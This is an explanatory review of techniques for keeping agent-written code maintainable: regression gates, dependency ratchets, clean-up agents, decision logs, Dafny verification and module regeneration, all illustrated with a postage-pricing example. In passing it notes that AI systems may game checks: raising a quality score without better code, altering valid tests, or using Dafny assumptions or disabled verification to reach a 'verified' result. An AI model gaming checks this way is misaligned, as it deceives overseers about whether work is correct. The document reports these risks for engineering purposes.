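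Osmani's rule also favours careful human reading of this code, because some of these failures are hard to undo. A model trained on a faulty reward keeps what it learned even after somebody corrects the reward, whereas a corrected postage function gives the next customer the right price.

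## Methods for keeping agent-written code understandable

Careful reading takes a lot of time, so teams also look for ways to do less of it. Prompts that ask for clean code improve the first version but do little to stop quality from declining later, and a model trained on a quality score may learn to raise the score without improving the code. Other methods involve checking every change, reorganising the code, recording the reasons behind it, or replacing it.

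### Blocking regressions

A regression gate is a rule that nobody, human or agent, may merge a change until it passes all the project's tests. For example, when somebody corrects the price of a 2.5-kilo parcel, they add a test for the correct price, and the gate blocks any change that brings the old price back.

Gates target the failing tests that agents leave behind, which Pan and colleagues found to be the main cost of building on agent-written code.

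*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested coding agents without a gate. It gave ten recent models 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agent did not see the results. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. Only 51% of attempts ended with every test passing.

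Much of the failure over a series of requests comes from small risks compounding. The agents completed about 95% of requests when they took them one at a time. At that rate, they would complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 39% of attempts that got through all 20 without missing a request or breaking a test. When the earlier code had passed its checks, agents did almost as well on agent-written code as on human code, averaging one percentage point lower.

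The feedback an agent gets from a gate also matters. Telling the agent only that verification had failed, then giving it one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In a test with two of the models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds that reported only failure. Most teams would find it hard to match these results, because Cuadron and Gupta already had developer-written tests for each feature, while a team building something new has to write its own.

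AI review is a poor substitute for missing tests. When asked whether finished work was correct, the same ten models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Agents can write the missing tests, but those tests may require a wrong result. Suppose the postage function rounds to the nearest kilo when it should round up, so a 2.2-kilo parcel costs 7 instead of 9. An agent that bases its tests on the existing code may write one that requires the 7. When somebody later corrects the price, that test fails and blocks the correction.

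Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often tests generated from faulty code require the faulty behaviour. They took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects, planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests required the faulty behaviour, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Every version contained a fault, so these rates don't apply to correct code, but they are still a good reason to write tests from the request instead of from the finished program.

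Even a good test can become outdated. If the shop raises its price per kilo, the old price tests should fail, and someone who knows what the shop wants has to change them. An agent allowed to edit the tests could also mistake a valid test for an outdated one and change it when it had caught a real mistake.

Test suites also get slower as they grow. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a project whose full test run grew from about 90 minutes to 150 over 122 rounds of development. The project now runs the full suite weekly and a 40-minute version every round. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that picks the tests a change is most likely to affect, so the agent can run them before it saves its work.

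A gate does nothing about poor structure that leaves behaviour unchanged. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example from CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Only some requests need an access token, and the program marked the token as optional. An agent wrote new functions that always required one, which caused an error elsewhere. It then fixed the error by passing an empty string whenever there was no token.

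The program worked, but it now had two ways to represent a missing token, and programmers would have to remember both. The proper fix was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to each function's declaration. This is one anecdote about an older agent, but a gate would still let the same kind of change through today.

### Fixed boundaries between modules

People can also decide in advance how to divide a program into modules and which modules may depend on which. An automatic check then reads the import statements, the lines that let one file use code from another, and rejects any change that adds a forbidden dependency. If a shop bans its postage code from importing the customer database, a programmer who changes the database has one less place to check.

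*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the most ambitious use of this method. Starting in August 2025, a small team at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines in five months, and Codex wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. The engineers designed the tools, rules and documents around the agents, work Lopopolo calls harness engineering.

Each business area in the product has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Areas access shared services, such as login, through a single interface. Custom checks enforce these rules, file size limits, and naming conventions. When a check fails, the agent gets an error message with instructions for fixing the problem.

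Lopopolo says that teams usually postpone this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents need it early. The account usefully describes a working method but is weak evidence that the method keeps code understandable. OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo reports no measurements of structure and no comparison with a similar project without the rules. The team also organised the code primarily for Codex to understand, and accepts that the code doesn't always match human taste.

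The team blocks few merges, reasoning that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting slows the work down. That only works if the corrections come quickly. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

Existing programs are harder to bring under control because they usually break some of the rules already. Teams often handle this with a ratchet, a check that tolerates old violations but blocks new ones. There are several ways to build one:

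| What happens to the forbidden imports | Limit on the total | Fixed list of exceptions | List that shrinks after each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent removes one and adds a different one | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| An agent removes one and later puts it back | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Zhang (2026), in *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation*, tested these designs on 480 artificial changes. The shrinking list gave the right answer every time, the fixed list 420 times, and the limit on the total 360 times. An existing free tool, dependency-cruiser, did as well as Zhang's version of the shrinking list.

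But these checks can only block dependencies they detect. Zhang could establish all the dependencies of only 166 out of 240 files from four JavaScript and TypeScript projects, partly because some imports pointed to files that didn't exist until somebody built the program. A third of the files were deliberately difficult, so the share that can be fully resolved is probably higher in ordinary use. A check should report files it can't fully resolve as unknown, because passing them would give false reassurance.

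A written rule is much less reliable than an enforced one. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined the instruction files that projects keep for their agents and found 184 dependency rules that a program could check. Existing code already broke at least 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those violations remained. One file prohibited importing a certain library in business code, which already imported it in 107 places. An agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance. Ghimire and Damian suggest that these files state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

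Strict architecture can also make tasks harder. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Dente and colleagues in which adding architectural constraints lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. Ghimire and Damian give the drop in the same study as 27 points. Some of this loss might be worth accepting if the constraints make later changes easier, but neither summary covers whether they do.

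Import checks also can't show whether a module makes sense. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes rules that a program can verify, such as a ban on circular dependencies, from rules about a module's responsibilities, which require judgement. An agent could pass a check that bans importing `billable_kilos` by copying it into the postage module, but the shop would then have two copies to maintain.

### Clean-up by agents

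Lopopolo's team found that Codex imitated existing patterns in the code, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote down principles, such as using shared functions instead of writing new copies. Agents now regularly search for code that breaks these principles and propose small refactorings. An engineer can review most of these in under a minute, which saves time, but nobody can learn much about the code that quickly.

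In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) tested what happens when a model cleans up the same code repeatedly. They asked GPT-5.1 to make each of 230 short Java files more readable, then gave it the result with the same request, for five rounds. They also repeated the test on versions of the files with meaningless names or without comments.

The model made most of its changes early. It left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. Files that started with meaningless names ended up much like the others, so the model seems to apply a fairly consistent standard for good code. But when the prompt emphasised names, the model kept renaming, changing about a fifth of the lines each round. A team that runs clean-ups regularly should therefore tell the agent when to stop.

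Peitek and colleagues didn't measure whether people found the results easier to read. The average file went from about three methods to six, which would lower its complexity scores whether or not the split helped readers. The model also removed nearly all the comments among the lines of code. If a comment in the postage function identifies 3 as the carrier's base charge, removing that comment makes the file tidier but deletes the only record of why the number is there.

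The clean-ups mostly left behaviour unchanged, and the share of passing tests fell by less than one percentage point per round. But small risks add up over repeated clean-ups. If each weekly clean-up had a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 41%.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, found far more changes in behaviour. They asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the new versions gave a different result from the original on at least one input. About a fifth of these (202 of 933) passed all the existing tests.

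The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dristi and Dwyer used older models and counted a program as changed if it behaved differently on even one of more than a thousand inputs. Peitek and colleagues measured the share of individual tests that passed, and excused failures they considered superficial. Current agents can run the code and correct themselves, so they may change a program's behavior less often than the models Dristi and Dwyer tested.

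Differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, is a useful safeguard because the old program supplies the expected answers. Suppose an agent tidies a postage function by replacing `math.ceil(kg)` with `int(kg + 0.5)`. The tests for whole kilos and for 2.5 kilos still pass, but comparing the two versions at all 50 possible weights shows that their prices differ at 20. The method is harder to apply to a program that sends emails or changes a database, and it doesn't show whether the old answer was right.

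Agents are much better at carrying out a refactoring than at choosing one. *CodeTaste* (2026) scored agents on whether they preserved behaviour and how closely their changes matched refactorings that people had made in real projects. The best agents scored up to 70% with detailed instructions, but below 8% when they had to work out what needed improving. The benchmark compares each change with one human solution, so some of the low-scoring changes may have been reasonable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people should still choose the design.

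### Keeping a record of intent

Tidying and testing cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Alongside the code, teams can keep a specification of what the program should do, a design note on how its parts fit together, and a decision log of what somebody chose and why. For the postage function, a log entry might read: "The 3 is the carrier's base charge. We round part-kilos up because the carrier bills that way. We tried `round`, but it undercharges for 2.5 kilos."

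That entry takes a minute to write while the agent still has its test results and the shop owner remembers the request. The entry would keep a later agent from putting `round` back.

Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance for the agent in one large file. The file crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and it stores plans and decision logs alongside the code. Another agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

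The main difficulty is keeping two descriptions consistent, and how hard that is depends on what they describe. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations, from 3,346 projects, and estimated that only 2.2% were wrong. When a change made a statement out of date, somebody corrected it in 61% of cases, usually in the same change. The rest tended to stay wrong for months. Ghimire and Damian could follow most statements for less than two months, so the long-term error rate may be higher.

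A program can check a recorded file location by looking for the folder, but it can't easily discover that a recorded reason is out of date, for example because the carrier has stopped charging 3. Many records don't include reasons. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave none.

The timing of a record matters too. According to *Nidus* (2026), agents in one organisation wrote specifications after the code, so the organisation introduced an automatic rule that the specification must come first. Specifications and tests based on finished code are likely to repeat its mistakes. Writing the specification first lets people challenge it before the code exists, though it may still be wrong.

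A team can test whether a description of code is complete by having a model rebuild the code from the description alone, then comparing the two programs on many inputs. *DIFUZZI* (2026), which presents a tool for such comparisons, mentions an earlier study that judged code summaries this way. For example, if a rebuilt postage function charges a different price for a 2.5-kilo parcel, the description probably left out a rounding rule. But a rebuilt program can match the original perfectly even if the description doesn't explain why the code works the way it does.

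It also helps to write as much of the documentation as possible in a form that a program can run. "A 2.5-kilo parcel costs 9" can be both a line in the documentation and a test, so nobody has to keep two versions consistent. For everything else, the team has to decide which description takes precedence when they conflict. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects often resolved violations by changing the description of the architecture instead of the code. That removes the contradiction but may erase the design the team wanted.

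### Proving that code meets its specification

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. A person or an agent writes a specification in a precise language, and a program called a verifier checks that the code satisfies it. This is what a specification for sorting whole numbers looks like in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

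```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first `ensures` line requires the numbers in the result to be in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy that line, so the second requires the result to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together, these lines allow only one result for any list.

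Sorting a shop's orders takes more care than sorting numbers. If the shop sorts by price, it may want orders with the same price to stay in date order. A program can satisfy both conditions in the specification and still shuffle those orders, so the specification needs another line to preserve the date order. The specification also doesn't cover speed.

To check a loop, the verifier usually needs to be given a statement that stays true on every pass. For a sort that repeatedly puts the smallest remaining number in the next position, the statement is that the numbers placed so far are in order and none is larger than any remaining number. An agent can propose such a statement, read the verifier's error message and try again. If the verifier is sound and the agent can't weaken the specification, the verifier will never accept a program that violates it, however many attempts the agent makes.

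Agents are already good at formally verifying small programs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly repairs code and proofs using the verifier's feedback. It verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in DafnyBench, a benchmark that requires the model to supply missing proof hints. It also did substantially better than GPT-5.5 alone on 250 competition problems that required writing both the program and the proof. For larger tasks, *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified codebases, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether they can resolve real issues with machine-checked proofs.

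Breen and colleagues also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things. A proved program can still be too slow, or its specification can leave out something users need. In the worst case, the proof establishes almost nothing, which is the problem *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is named for. Dafny also lets a programmer mark a claim as true without proof or switch off verification for part of a program. Both features have legitimate uses, but an agent working towards a "verified" message could misuse them. People therefore need to check the specification and any assumptions, even if they don't read the code.

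Relying on a specification and a proof instead of understanding the code can work very well for sorting. The specification is three lines long, and somebody who trusts the proof can use the function without knowing how it works. This approach is less useful for software like the postage function, where the rule is about as long as the code and the main risk is misunderstanding what the shop wants.

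Proving that code meets its specification doesn't make it readable. A ten-line sort and a thousand-line sort full of copied branches can satisfy the same specification. The proof's loop invariants may help a reader, since they record why each loop works, but an agent that found them by trial and error may leave useless ones behind. Anyone who wants to change the sort to order by date still has to understand the code or replace it.

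### Replacing code instead of maintaining it

Because agents write code quickly, a team can sometimes discard a module and have an agent write a new one from the module's specification and tests. The old code's poor structure doesn't matter if the team will never edit it.

The postage function is an ideal candidate for replacement. It takes a weight and returns a price, keeps no records, and has only 50 possible inputs, so the shop can test them all. If the price rule changes, the shop can update the tests and request a new function without reading the old one. A sorting function with a complete specification is also a good candidate, provided the new version is fast enough.

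Stored data makes a module harder to replace, because the new code must still read what the old code saved. Suppose a module has saved customers' orders for five years, and early versions wrote dates in a different format. The old code handles both formats through an ugly special case. A cleaner rewrite without that case could pass every test that uses new orders but fail to read the old ones.

Other programs also depend on how a module behaves, including details that nobody meant to guarantee. If the accounts program relies on the postage module returning an error when a parcel has no weight, a new postage module that charges 3 instead will cause problems in the accounts program. The specification has to include every such detail, but its authors may not know them all.

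Each rewrite of a module brings a new risk of losing behaviour that users rely on but nobody recorded. Suppose there are three such behaviours, absent from both the specification and the tests, and each rewrite has an independent 90% chance of preserving each one. The chance that all three survive is 73% for one rewrite and about 4% for ten in a row. An ordinary repair leaves most of the old code unchanged, so it is less likely to disturb unrecorded behaviour.

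There is little direct evidence on how well regeneration works. The closest is from *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), in which agents had to move 20 whole projects to new technology, such as another programming language, without changing their behaviour. Only 28 of 520 attempts passed every stage of checking, and language rewrites scored lowest. Of the 340 attempts that actually made the move, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed them all.

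Those projects are much larger than a single module, and the agents could read the old code, so the success rate doesn't transfer directly. Bun's translation shows that a large rewrite can work with a thorough test suite and close supervision, although it still caused regressions. Regeneration is safer for small modules with fixed interfaces, where a team can compare the old and new versions on many inputs before deleting the old one.
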